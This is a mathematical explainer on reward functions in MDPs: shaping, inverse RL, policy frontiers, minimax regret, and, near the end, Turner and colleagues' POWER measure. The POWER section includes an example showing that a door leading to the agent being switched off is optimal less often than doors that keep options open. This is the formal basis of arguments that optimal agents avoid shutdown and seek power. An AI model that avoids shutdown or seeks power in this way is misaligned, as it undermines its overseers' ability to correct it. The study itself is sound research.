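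In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that the optimal policies stay the same if every state s is given any number Φ(s), called a potential, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′. With γ = ½, and Φ = 1 in B and 0 in A, moving to B earns an extra ½ and moving back loses 1. After discounting, the round trip adds ½ − ½ × 1 = 0. Setting Φ = −V gives the first part of the formula above. They also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some MDP.

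*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) interprets shaping as a gradient and strengthens an earlier result on when shaping is the only addition to the reward that always preserves the optimal policies. Shaping in this sense resembles the changes in height along a route, which cancel over a round trip.

The converse concerns reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. In a known environment with a known reward, many other changes also preserve them. For example, raising the penalty for staying from 1 to 5 is not shaping, but alternating is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

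### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

Suppose an observer knows the transition probabilities, sees the agent's whole policy and is certain that it is optimal. On the four-room grid, a state-action reward consists of 416 numbers, which the formula expresses using 104 free values and 312 penalties. The observer learns only that the penalties aren't negative, so the possible rewards still form a region with the full 416 dimensions.

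Requiring a state reward removes most of the freedom that comes from shaping, but many rewards still fit the policy. If always staying in A is optimal for an agent that starts there, then r(A) ≥ r(B), which rules out half of the plane of possible rewards. The remaining half includes the constant rewards, under which leaving A is also optimal.

All the rewards in the table above lead to alternating, but the choice among them can matter when conditions change. Poiani and colleagues mention that one purpose of recovering a reward is to train agents for conditions that differ from the original ones. Suppose the door out of A sticks, so moving from A succeeds only half the time, and the agent gets the reward for the action whether or not it succeeds. With 1 for each move, the agent should keep trying, for a total of 2. With the rewards in the last row, starting from A, always moving is worth −3.2,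 moving to B and staying there is worth about −3.3, and staying in A is worth −2, so the agent should stay in A.

The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, because its bonuses depend on where the agent lands, whereas the table contains averages calculated for a door that always opens. If the agent lost the 4 only on arriving in B, alternating would remain optimal. The observer can't tell from the original behaviour whether the rewards follow the table or depend on where the agent lands.

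Watching the agent with the sticking door would distinguish the two rewards. This fits findings cited in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that combining behaviour from several tasks reduced ambiguity about the reward.

Observing less skilled people can also help narrow down the reward function. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that wants to know what its professional drivers are optimising and can also observe its test drivers and juniors. Suppose alternating is optimal and the observer knows that always staying is worse by at most ½ from either start. Staying for ever incurs the same penalty at every step, for a discounted total of twice that penalty, so each penalty is at most ¼. In general, each weaker driver limits the penalties on actions that this driver takes and the best driver doesn't, so a driver who behaves exactly like the best one adds no information.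 Comparing drivers on the same track reveals nothing directly about V, however many drivers there are, because V adds the same amount to everyone's return.

Kim and colleagues assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, rather than requiring an optimal demonstrator. They keep the reward functions that satisfy every limit and prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges this set. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and the entries of each occupancy measure also sum to 1. If the first demonstrator always stays in A, it is optimal under a reward of 1 for staying in A. A second demonstrator who alternates earns nothing under this reward and so falls short by 1. Any limit below 1 for the second demonstrator therefore rules out this reward.

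Kim and colleagues also prove that the remaining rewards nearly fit the unseen optimal policy if the demonstrators' limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy's occupancy measure. Methods that fit a single reward by maximum likelihood lack this guarantee and tend to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared bad habits. The advantage of Kim and colleagues' approach depends on the limits being right, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

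None of this removes the constant reward, which makes every demonstrator optimal. Kim and colleagues warn that a linear program may return it unless something in the program prevents this, so they need a further rule for choosing a reward from the set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) argues that no method can estimate the set itself efficiently in large state spaces, even with the simplifying assumptions that make some other large problems tractable.

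### Which policies can be optimal

Any deterministic policy can be the only optimal policy for some state-action reward, but with state rewards, only deterministic policies that pass the previous section's tests can have a strictly best occupancy measure.

A stochastic policy can be optimal only if the actions it chooses among in each state are equally good. Poiani and colleagues show that every action an optimal policy takes with positive probability must have value exactly V(s). In the formula, all these actions have zero penalty, so the agent could take any one of them every time and do equally well.

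Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in A to decide whether to leave, and stays in B once it gets there. If the reward is 0 for moving from B and 1 for everything else, this policy earns 2 and is optimal. Always staying and moving once also earn 2, while alternating earns 4/3. Raising the reward for staying in A to 1.01 makes always staying strictly better than tossing the coin, and lowering it to 0.99 makes moving once strictly better. A policy that tosses a coin in both states has an occupancy measure inside the triangle, so it is optimal only when the policies at all three corners earn the same.

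Ties between optimal policies are a problem when one agent uses rewards to influence another. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* studies a leader who adds rewards to certain states, within a budget, and a follower who then picks an optimal policy. For example, a network defender might set up fake hosts to lure an attacker away from real ones. Suppose the follower starts in A with a reward of 1 there and 0 in B, and the leader wants it in B. With a budget of exactly 1, the leader can only make the two states equal, so the follower may still stay in A. With a budget of 1.2, the leader can make moving to B and staying there worth 2.2, compared with 2 for staying in A.

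The paper recommends rewards in the interior of a region, where neither the follower's way of breaking ties nor a small error about its preferences changes the outcome. It proves that a best solution of this kind exists if the leader could achieve the best payoff without spending the whole budget, assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Sometimes no allocation produces a unique best response, as when the leader in the two-state example with state rewards wants the follower to alternate.

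### Sets of policies that no reward can select

So far the question has been about one policy at a time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer who finds several policies acceptable can choose a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse, if the reward can depend only on current states and actions.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to be consistent, either staying in both states, A and B, or moving in both. If both policies are optimal from every start, they have the same values V, so staying and moving both attain the maximum in the Bellman equation at A and at B. A policy that stays in one state and moves in the other then also attains the maximum in both states, so all four policies are optimal. Therefore, no state-action reward can make only the two consistent policies optimal.

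Whether a reward can make only the two consistent policies, always staying and always moving, optimal depends on where the agent starts. If it always starts in A, a reward of 0 for staying in B and 1 for everything else gives a return of 2 for always staying, 2 for always moving and 1 for moving once and then staying, so only the consistent policies are optimal. If it starts in A or B with probability ½ each, the occupancy polytope is a quadrilateral with the consistent policies at opposite corners. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so any reward that makes both of them optimal gives every policy the same return.

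Abel and colleagues make the same point with an example in which three of four policies are acceptable. If those three are optimal, so is the fourth. They also consider a weaker requirement, which lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. A reward function can meet this requirement in their example. With the random start, if moving everywhere is the only unacceptable policy, a reward of −1 per move gives it a return of −2, while staying everywhere returns 0 and the two mixed policies return −½ each.

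The weaker requirement doesn't help a designer who wants consistency, because no reward makes both consistent policies earn more than both mixed ones. The quadrilateral's diagonals cross at a point that is ¾ of staying everywhere plus ¼ of moving everywhere, and also the average of the two mixed policies. Under any reward, the corresponding averages of the policies' returns are therefore equal.

This limitation matters little if any consistent policy will do, because the designer can pick one and reward it. It becomes serious when the agent has to make the choice itself, or when the designer wants to rank all the policies, including bad ones. Abel and colleagues prove that some rankings of policies and of individual paths are also impossible to express with a reward. They provide polynomial-time algorithms that either find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

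### Goals that aren't linear in the measure

A designer may instead want the agent to divide its time in a certain way, with a state measure as close as possible to (4/3, 2/3). The natural objective is to minimise the squared distance

(f(A) − 4/3)² + (f(B) − 2/3)².

Alternating scores 0, the best possible score, and no other state measure achieves it. Even so, no state reward makes alternating strictly best. A state-action reward can, but only because alternating is a corner of the triangle. If the target is the measure of an agent that tosses a coin in both states, no reward of either kind makes that measure strictly best.

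The squared distance is a convex function of the measure, so its value at the average of two measures is never more than the average of its values at the two. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies minimising such functions over the occupancy polytope. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) applies the same idea to imitation, measuring how far an agent is from an expert by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their occupancy measures, a standard way to compare probability distributions. This objective is convex in the agent's occupancy measure but, in general, not in the policy's action probabilities.

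A reward that changes from round to round can solve these problems, as *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) describes. The reward in each round is the negative gradient of the objective at the average occupancy measure of the policies so far. The negative gradient is the direction in which the objective falls fastest.

If the first policy in the example always stays, its measure is (2, 0). The negative gradient is then (−4/3, 4/3), which makes B the better state, so the best response is to move to B and stay there. The average measure becomes (3/2, 1/2). This still puts too much time in A, so the second best response is the same as the first. The average of the three measures is (4/3, 2/3), which equals the target.

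No round produced the alternating policy. The result is a mixture that, with probability 1/3, always stays and otherwise moves once, which is the biased coin from earlier. The gradient is zero at the target, so the final reward makes every policy optimal and could not be used by itself to train a new agent. So "reward is enough" is true of a sequence of rewards together with a record of the policies they produced.

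Milosevic and Scherf use the gradient more locally. A smooth objective is almost linear near the current policy, so an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps can treat the gradient as an ordinary reward and update it as the policy changes.

### Changing the problem instead of the reward

One response to these limits is to add information to the state. To favour consistency, a designer can record the agent's previous action in the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats it. With the random start, both consistent policies then earn ½ + ¼ + … = 1. A policy that stays in A and moves from B earns 1 if it starts in A, but only ½ if it starts in B, because it changes its action after the first step. It therefore earns ¾ on average, and by symmetry so does the other mixed policy. Among the original four policies, the two consistent ones now have the highest return.

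Equivalently, one can keep the same states and let the reward depend on the history. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. Remembering one action only doubles the number of states here, but remembering the last ten would multiply it by about a thousand. The agent can also base its actions on the memory. In the example, it could stay for ever if it starts in A and alternate if it starts in B. This policy earns the full 1, but it isn't one the designer intended.

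Another option is to add a constraint, such as the earlier limit on visits to B. With a reward of 1 in B and a limit of 2/3 discounted visits, (4/3, 2/3) is the only optimal state measure. However, the designer has to know the right limit in advance, and the constraint doesn't distinguish alternating from tossing the biased coin.

A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward, with one component or several, to make a set of acceptable policies more desirable than the other policies. With enough components, such a reward exists for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

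## Listing the whole frontier

The most direct way to list the frontier is to go through every deterministic policy. We solve a linear system for each policy's occupancy measure, merge the measures that give the same return under every allowed reward, and test each remaining measure against the others. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are up to |A|^|S| policies. With two actions per state, ten states give 1,024 policies, which a laptop can handle easily. Twenty states give about a million, and thirty give about a billion.

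Much of this effort goes into choosing actions for states the agent never reaches. A program can avoid this by choosing an action for a state only after the policy reaches that state. In the two-state example, this leaves three policies starting from A instead of four.

Brute force is also hard to improve on when the reward can be any function of state and action, because every distinct measure is then on the frontier and any algorithm has to list them all. Better algorithms help when the frontier is much smaller than the set of policies.

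For example, suppose each step in B earns b and each move earns m, where b and m can be any numbers between −1 and 1. Starting from A, always staying earns 0, moving once and then staying earns b + m, and alternating earns ⅔b + 2m. All three policies are on the frontier.

### πWitness

Regan and Boutilier adapted their πWitness algorithm from a method for POMDPs. In a POMDP, the value of a policy is linear in the agent's beliefs about its state, just as it is linear in the reward here. The algorithm keeps a list of policies and an agenda of those whose variations it still has to examine.

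1. Pick any allowed reward, solve the MDP, and put the optimal policy on the list and on the agenda.
2. Take a policy off the agenda. For each state and action, form the variation that takes this action once in this state and then follows the policy.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward under which the variation earns more than everything on the list.
4. If there is one, solve the MDP for that reward, add the optimal policy to the list and the agenda, and try the same variation again. Otherwise go on to the next variation.
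5. Stop when the agenda is empty.

Suppose the first reward is b = 0 and m = −1, so the list starts with always staying. One variation is to move from A once and then stay in B, which earns b + m. It beats always staying, which earns 0, by the most at b = m = 1. The optimal policy under that reward is alternating, which earns 8/3, so we add it to the list. The variation still beats both listed policies at b = 1 and m = −⅓, where it earns ⅔ and they each earn 0. The variation is optimal under this reward, and adding it completes the list.

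When the agenda is empty, the list is complete. Suppose a policy were missing, and take a reward under which it earns more than every listed policy. Let π be the best listed policy for that reward. Since π isn't optimal, some one-step change improves it, by the argument behind the Bellman equation. The changed policy then earns more than every listed policy under that reward, so the algorithm would have found a witness reward.

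The list may contain policies that only tie for best, because the solver can return any optimal policy. Regan and Boutilier's definition of "nondominated" includes these policies. The strict definition excludes them, and one more pass with the test from the earlier section removes them.

Step 3 slows down as the list grows, because its linear program has a constraint for every policy on it. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with 64 states, the average running time rose from about 1 second with two reward parameters to 80,642 seconds (about 22 hours) with eight.

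### Crossing borders

The optimality regions cover the space of rewards, so one can also list the frontier by moving from region to region. Oh and Kim's geometric traversal algorithm starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward and writes down the inequalities that bound that policy's region. For each inequality, it uses a linear program to search for an allowed reward that violates that inequality by a small margin and satisfies all the others. If one exists, the algorithm solves the MDP with that reward. If the resulting policy is new, the algorithm adds it to the list and to an agenda of policies to process in the same way. The search ends when the agenda is empty.

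In the example, the policy that stays in both states is optimal when m ≤ −b and m ≤ b. Crossing the border m = −b leads to the policy that moves once and then stays, which is optimal when m ≥ −b and b ≥ 3m. Crossing the border b = 3m then leads to the policy that alternates between the states.

This reaches every region because the set of allowed rewards is convex, so a straight line within the set joins any two rewards. Shifting the line slightly makes it cross the borders between regions one at a time.

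The linear programs don't use the list. Each has one variable per reward parameter and at most |S||A| constraints from the region, besides those that define the allowed rewards. With the policies in a hash table, checking whether a policy is new takes about the same time however long the list is. The total running time is therefore proportional to the size of the frontier, with a factor that depends on the size of the MDP. This is the advantage over πWitness, and it made the method orders of magnitude faster in Oh and Kim's tests.

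When even this takes too long, their approximate version draws a random reward and a random straight line through it. It finds the two points where the line leaves the current region, steps slightly beyond each, solves the MDP there and continues along the line. When the line is finished, it draws another. This method finds the next region without a linear program, but no fixed number of lines guarantees a complete list.

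### Checking corners

A different method, from Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gives a guarantee at every stage. The *error* for a given reward is the gap between the optimal return and the best return on the list. The method divides the allowed rewards into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, the best listed return is linear in the reward. The optimal return is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so the error is convex in each region. A convex function on a polytope has its maximum at a corner, so solving the MDP at the corners of the regions is enough to find the largest error over all allowed rewards.

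The algorithm adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error to the list, works out the new corners and repeats. It can stop once no corner has an error above a chosen limit ε, at which point no allowed reward has an error above ε either. With ε = 0, the list contains the whole frontier. It may also contain policies that only tie for optimal at a corner, so meeting the strict definition again requires a final pass to remove them.

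In the experiments, the error fell below 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small MDPs, but the gap narrowed as the number of reward parameters grew, because the number of corners increases quickly with dimension. A square has 4 corners and an eight-dimensional cube has 256, not counting any added by the regions inside it.

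Researchers in multi-objective planning call the same idea *optimistic linear support*. The unknowns are now the objectives' weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every such weighting. The smallest such set has a policy for each point on the frontier for these rewards.

Let the objectives be discounted time in B, with weight w, and the discounted number of moves, with weight 1 − w. Solving at w = 0 gives the policy that alternates, which scores (⅔, 2). Solving at w = 1 gives the policy that moves once, which scores (1, 1). These policies tie at w = ¾, the only new corner, where both have a return of 1. Solving there gives an optimal return of 1 as well, so the method stops after three solutions. The policy that always stays isn't on the list because it is strictly best only if some weight is negative.

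The method is called "optimistic" because it calculates an upper bound on what any policy could earn at each open corner, then tries the corner with the largest possible improvement first. The first two solutions show that no policy scores above 1 for time in B or above 2 for moves, so at w = ¾ no policy can earn more than ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25. A user who can accept an error of 0.25 could stop before the third solution.

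### Minimax regret

These algorithms grew out of work on the *reward-uncertain MDP*, in which a bounded polytope R of possible rewards replaces the single reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that a designer might have only such a set because people find it hard to express preferences as exact numbers, and a reward function needs a number for every state and action. People may also rate a state highly because of where it leads, when the reward should cover only the state itself.

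Choosing a policy by its return under the worst possible reward can be far too cautious. If the state rewards in A and B can each be anything from 0 to 1, the worst reward is 0 in both. Every policy then has a return of 0, so the criterion ranks all policies equally.

Regan and Boutilier use *minimax regret* instead, which they define in three stages for an occupancy measure f:

- The regret of f under a reward r is the optimal return under r minus f · r.
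- The maximum regret of f is its largest regret for any r in R.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in R is the true one.

This can be seen as a game in which the designer picks f, and an adversary picks a reward r and a rival policy g to make (g − f) · r as large as possible. For any r, the adversary's best choice of g is a policy that is optimal for r, and the frontier always contains one. So the designer only has to guard against policies on the frontier.

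When both state rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses always staying with probability t and moving once with probability 1 − t has a largest regret of 1 − t if only A gives a reward and t if only B does. The larger of the two is smallest at t = ½, so the earlier fair coin toss achieves the minimax regret of ½.

Asking the user a question can reduce the minimax regret. If the answer to "Is the reward in A at least ½?" is yes, the second regret falls to t/2. The best t is then 2/3, and the minimax regret is 1/3. By symmetry, the answer no also gives 1/3. Regan and Boutilier's elicitation procedure uses questions of this kind, with the current minimax-regret solution determining which state-action pair to ask about. As the set of possible rewards shrinks, some policies drop off the frontier. It helps to store, with each policy, a reward for which it is optimal. If that reward is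 still possible, the policy stays on the list (with ties allowed) and needs no new test.

Computing minimax regret is NP-hard. The standard approach alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the few rival policies and rewards collected so far. The second finds the rival and reward that give this policy the most regret and adds them to the collection. If that regret is no greater than the policy's maximum against those already collected, the policy is optimal. In Regan and Boutilier's earlier method, the second step needed an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, or 416 of them on the four-room grid. Given the frontier, it needs only a small linear program for each policy on it. On random MDPs with up to seven states, the new version took roughly a tenth of the time.

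An incomplete list can still give a good answer. If the best listed policy is within ε of optimal for every possible reward, then regret calculated from the list is too low by at most ε. A policy that minimises the maximum regret calculated this way therefore has a true maximum regret within ε of the minimum. Regan and Boutilier state a looser bound of 2ε. The corner method provides such an ε, but stopping πWitness early doesn't.

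### How long the list gets

Oh and Kim ran their approximate method and an early-stopping version of πWitness on random MDPs with five actions. Each run stopped once the relative error in minimax regret fell below a chosen level, or after 20 minutes. The table gives averages for an error below 5%. These results are well over a decade old, so the times themselves matter less than how the two methods compare.

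| States | Reward dimensions | Size of frontier | Approximate traversal | πWitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s, 12.7 policies | 2.5 s, 14.3 policies |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 3.25 s, 154.6 policies | 108.9 s, 71.1 policies |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 22.0 s, 442 policies | 356.8 s, 50.3 policies |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 26.1 s, 729.6 policies | 243.1 s, 72.2 policies |

In the last setting, the approximate traversal came within 1% in 32.5 seconds with 841.6 policies, about 8% of the frontier. πWitness has no result at that level for any of the three larger settings, but it needed only a tenth as many policies to come within 5%. Oh and Kim attribute this difference to their method having no rule for choosing the most useful policies first. Each of these averages comes from only five to ten MDPs. A shorter list makes every later regret calculation faster, so a slower search that yields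 one may be better if a designer will recompute regret after every question to a user.

Even the longest of these frontiers contains only a tiny fraction of the deterministic policies, whose number has 45 digits for 64 states and five actions. This is because, as explained earlier, only k totals of behaviour matter when there are k reward parameters. If the only parameter is the reward per move, the three policies in the example become the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Only the ends of that segment are corners, so the policy that moves once drops out, as would all but the smallest and largest totals in an MDP of any size. With two parameters the totals form a polygon, which can have many corners, and each further parameter adds a dimension in which policies can differ.

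Regan and Boutilier's parameters are easy to overcount because their rewards came in pairs, one value for each setting of a yes-or-no attribute. Raising both values in a pair by the same amount adds the same constant to every policy's return, so only the difference between them matters. Their two, four, six and eight parameters are therefore really one, two, three and four. Their frontiers for 64 states and four parameters had only about 10 policies, a thousand times fewer than Oh and Kim found, but those four parameters were really two. Their average of about 2 policies for two parameters is what a line segment should give, since those two parameters are really one.

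Oh and Kim probably counted each attribute once, because they include settings with three dimensions, which pairs could not produce. If so, the two sets of results are fairly close, at 760 against 1,252 policies for three dimensions and 6,100 against 10,697 for four. The useful number for estimating the size of a frontier is the number of independent ways the reward can change the ranking of policies.

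### When the list is wrong

A program that stops normally can still return an incomplete list. The geometric traversal is the most vulnerable to this because it relies on finding every border.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the first policy moves from A and stays in B. Both choices have the same condition, r(B) ≥ r(A). If the program treats it as two inequalities, it searches for a reward that violates one and satisfies the other, but no such reward exists. It therefore finds no neighbour and stops with one policy, though the frontier from A has two. Merging inequalities that are multiples of each other before looking for neighbours fixes this.

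The search can also skip a region, because Oh and Kim's linear program, as printed, accepts any reward on the far side of the border, however far away. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, each step in A earns p, and each move costs ½, with p between −1 and 1. The agent should go to B and stay there when p is below −½, go to A and stay there when p is above ½, and stay where it is when p is in between. From the first region the program may choose p = 1, and from the last it may choose p = −1. The search then stops without finding the middle policy, which is best for half of the possible rewards. To avoid this, the program should pick a point in the middle of the shared border and choose a reward just beyond it.

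Even then, the search can miss regions narrower than the step. Missing one loses little return, because a policy ties with its neighbour at the border of its region and its lead grows only in proportion to the distance from that border. But the count of policies will be wrong, so a change in the frontier's size when the step gets smaller is a sign that the search has missed some.

Unvisited states cause a more serious failure. Suppose each step in B adds a reward of −1 and each move between states adds a reward of m, with m between −2 and 2. From A, always staying is best when m is below ⅓, and alternating is best above it. A search that begins at m = −2 finds the policy that stays in both states. This policy's region ends at m = −1, where moving becomes the better action in B. The neighbouring policy stays in A and moves from B. Neither policy visits B when started from A, so both have the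 same measure. A program that discards repeated measures therefore drops the second policy and stops before it reaches the border at ⅓, where alternating becomes best.

One solution is to run the search with a start distribution that gives every state some probability, as Regan and Boutilier assume for πWitness, then recompute each policy's measure from the real start and merge duplicates. In the example, this would keep the two staying policies separate during the search and merge them at the end. The merged list is the correct frontier from A if the search was complete and returned no policies that merely tied. Each listed policy is then optimal from every state for a whole region of rewards, and a measure that is optimal throughout a region is strictly best somewhere in it.

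The remaining danger is that a time limit stops the search early, since an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one. A simple check is to draw random rewards, solve the MDP for each, and see whether the optimal return ever exceeds the best return among the listed policies. In the last example, a random m would reveal the missing policy 5 times in 12. The check would probably miss a policy that is best for only one reward in a million, and ruling out such missing policies requires checking the corners.

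### Exact Pareto fronts

Another way to build a list, taken from work on problems with several objectives, is to walk along the edges of the occupancy polytope. Mifrani and Noll do this for problems with a fixed number of steps. They maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights, to find a first Pareto-optimal vertex. Then they test its neighbours, keep those that are also Pareto-optimal, test the neighbours of those, and stop when no untested neighbours remain. The list is complete because edges between Pareto-optimal vertices connect all of them. This connectedness follows from general results on linear programs with several objectives, so it also holds for the discounted polytope.

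The method was tested on the design of a two-part system with a trade-off between cost and reliability. With 100 options for each part, there are 100 million deterministic policies, of which an average of 30.7 were Pareto-optimal.

Such a list can be longer than the frontier. In a smaller instance with five options per part, Mifrani and Noll list ten policies. These have only seven distinct scores, because the system's parts come up in random order and using one rule first and another second gives the same score as the reverse order. Three of the seven scores lie halfway between two others, up to rounding, which leaves four that are strictly best for some weighting. The policies with the other three scores are vertices of the polytope of policies, but they fall in the middle of an edge when only cost and reliability are considered.

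Luo and Pappas (2026) describe the exact front for long-run average costs. They prove that if two neighbouring vertices of the polytope are both Pareto-optimal, so is the whole edge between them. An agent can achieve any point on the edge by randomising in a single state. The search has to check only the neighbours of each vertex, at most 312 per vertex on the four-room grid.

Knowing more about the problem can reduce this work further. In Luo and Pappas's example, a sensor decides when to send its estimate over an unreliable channel, aiming to keep both the error and the number of transmissions low. Earlier work had shown that, under a condition on the channel, the best policy for any fixed penalty per transmission is to send once the time since the last successful update reaches some threshold. Luo and Pappas therefore need to check only the next higher and next lower thresholds as neighbours,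 and they trace the whole front without solving an MDP. In one case, a single threshold was best for every penalty from 108.7 to 178.1, so a designer who tried penalties one by one could solve the problem many times in that range and get the same policy each time.

These results concern average costs, and Luo and Pappas point to separate work for discounted costs. Under their assumptions, a policy's long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so the whole MDP has a single front. With discounting, early steps count the most, so each starting state has its own polytope and front, and the probabilities needed to reach a point on an edge also depend on that state.

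## Comparing states and actions by their frontiers

Each starting state has its own frontier, so we can compare frontiers to judge which of two states leaves an agent better placed if it will learn its reward only later. The obvious method of counting what the agent can reach from each state often gives the wrong answer.

Two hypothetical houses have two rooms each. In the right house, the agent can stay in either room, R1 or R2, or move to the other, as in the two-state example. In the left house, the agent can stay in L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step.

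An agent in L1 can reach two states, and so can an agent in R1. With state rewards, each frontier also contains two policies. The frontier from L1 consists of staying and alternating, and the frontier from R1 consists of staying and moving once. R1 is still the better place to start, because if the second room turns out to have the higher reward, an agent in the right house can stay there, while an agent in the left house can be there only every other step.

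Counting policies doesn't work either, because a second door between the same two rooms adds policies without letting the agent achieve anything new. Counting states also fails when the agent has no choice about which states it visits. An agent carried through a hundred rooms by a conveyor belt visits a hundred states, but only one occupancy measure is possible.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the common philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V(s) measures how well an agent can do from state s under one reward function, so they average it over a distribution of reward functions. For every reward function, some measure on the frontier attains V(s), so dominated behaviour, such as alternating in the right house, does not affect the average.

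Their definition makes two adjustments to this average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(s) − r(s)]

where E stands for the average over reward functions. They subtract r(s) because an agent in s receives it whatever it does. The rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). The factor in front therefore turns their sum into a weighted average, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

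If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards has mean n/(n+1), which is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two.

The agent can never leave a terminal state and receives the same reward there at every step, so POWER is 1/2. From R1, the agent can spend every later step in whichever room has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3.

For L1, let a and b be the rewards in L1 and L2. If the agent stays, its weighted average is a. If it alternates, it receives b, a, b, a and so on, with average (b + γa)/(1+γ). Since a is the same as (a + γa)/(1+γ), the better of the two is

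(max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ)

and its mean is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). At γ = ½ this is 11/18, or about 0.61. It falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because a short-sighted agent cares only about the next step, and from L1 it can choose either room for that step.

Turner and colleagues also prove that the POWER of a state is at most the expected value of the highest reward in any state. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and then stay there. Both rooms of the right house reach the limit if that house is the whole environment.

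When two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the width of the reward range. At γ = ½, L2 has POWER 5/9, which is 1/18 less than L1's and well within the bound of ½. The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, because a one-step delay matters less when the agent discounts future rewards less.

All these numbers depend on the reward distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 in the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has POWER 1 and all four rooms have POWER 0.

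### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can choose between for that step. Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can be an inaccurate measure of how much control an agent has.

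In either house, an agent that starts in the first room can arrange to be in either room at any later step, so its empowerment is one bit in both L1 and R1 for every n. The houses differ in that the agent can't stay in L2, but empowerment doesn't reflect this because it considers only one step at a time.

Empowerment can also depend too much on the choice of n. Suppose an agent in a hall picks one of two rooms, returns to the hall at the next step, and repeats this forever. Its empowerment is one bit when n is odd and zero when n is even, so it doesn't approach a limit as n grows. POWER doesn't have this problem, and at γ = ½ it is again 11/18, because the agent gets the higher of two rewards at odd steps and the hall's reward at even steps.

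Empowerment can also overlook how choices combine over time. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then ends up in one of two others. In one building, the first choice fixes the second, while in another the agent chooses freely both times. Both buildings have the same number of possible rooms at each step, but only in the second can the agent always combine the best first room with the best last one. Turner and colleagues suggest that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might solve these problems, though they consider POWER better suited to MDPs.

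### How often an action is optimal

An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. We can also compare actions by their *optimality probability*, the probability that at least one optimal policy takes the action when the reward is drawn at random. This is the probability that the reward falls in the optimality region of some policy that takes the action.

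An agent stands at a fork with three doors. One leads to a terminal state where the agent is switched off, and the other two lead to the halls of the left and right houses. From a hall the agent can enter either room, but it can't return to the fork. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 0, only the state immediately behind each door matters, so each door is best a third of the time. As γ approaches 1, only the place where the agent settles matters. Integrating over the rewards then shows that the right door is best about 47% of the time, the left door 29% and the door to being switched off 24%.

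In this example, the doors with more POWER behind them are also optimal more often, but this doesn't hold in every MDP. Suppose three rooms lie in a row, and an agent can stay in a room or move to the next one, but can't go back. At the start it can enter either room 1 or room 2. As γ approaches 1, POWER is 3/4 in room 1, where the agent can reach all three rooms, and 2/3 in room 2. But entering room 1 is optimal only 1/3 of the time, when room 1 has the highest reward. The other 2/3 of the time, the agent should go straight to room 2 and save a step.

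Turner and colleagues obtain the same four numbers in their own counterexample, which they use to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. POWER measures how much an agent can gain on average, while optimality probability measures how often an action is best, even if only by a single step's reward.

### Swapping rewards between states

A probability calculated for one reward distribution is weak evidence about an agent whose reward comes from another. Turner and colleagues therefore use the environment's symmetries to find comparisons that hold for every distribution.

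State s *contains a copy* of state s′ if, after swapping the names of some pairs of states, every non-dominated measure from s′ is also a measure from s. In the example, we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. At γ = ½, the measures from L1 are (2, 0) and (4/3, 2/3). The agent can achieve both of these and (1, 1) from R1, so R1 contains a copy of L1. L1 doesn't contain a copy of R1, because an agent in the left house can't stay in the second room.

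If L1 has more POWER than R1 under any given reward, swapping the rewards between the houses in the same way gives R1 more POWER than L1. After the swap, an agent in R1 can copy what the agent in L1 did before and earn as much, so R1's POWER is at least L1's old POWER. An agent in L1 can do only what an agent in R1 could do before, so L1's POWER is at most R1's old POWER, which was less than L1's old POWER.

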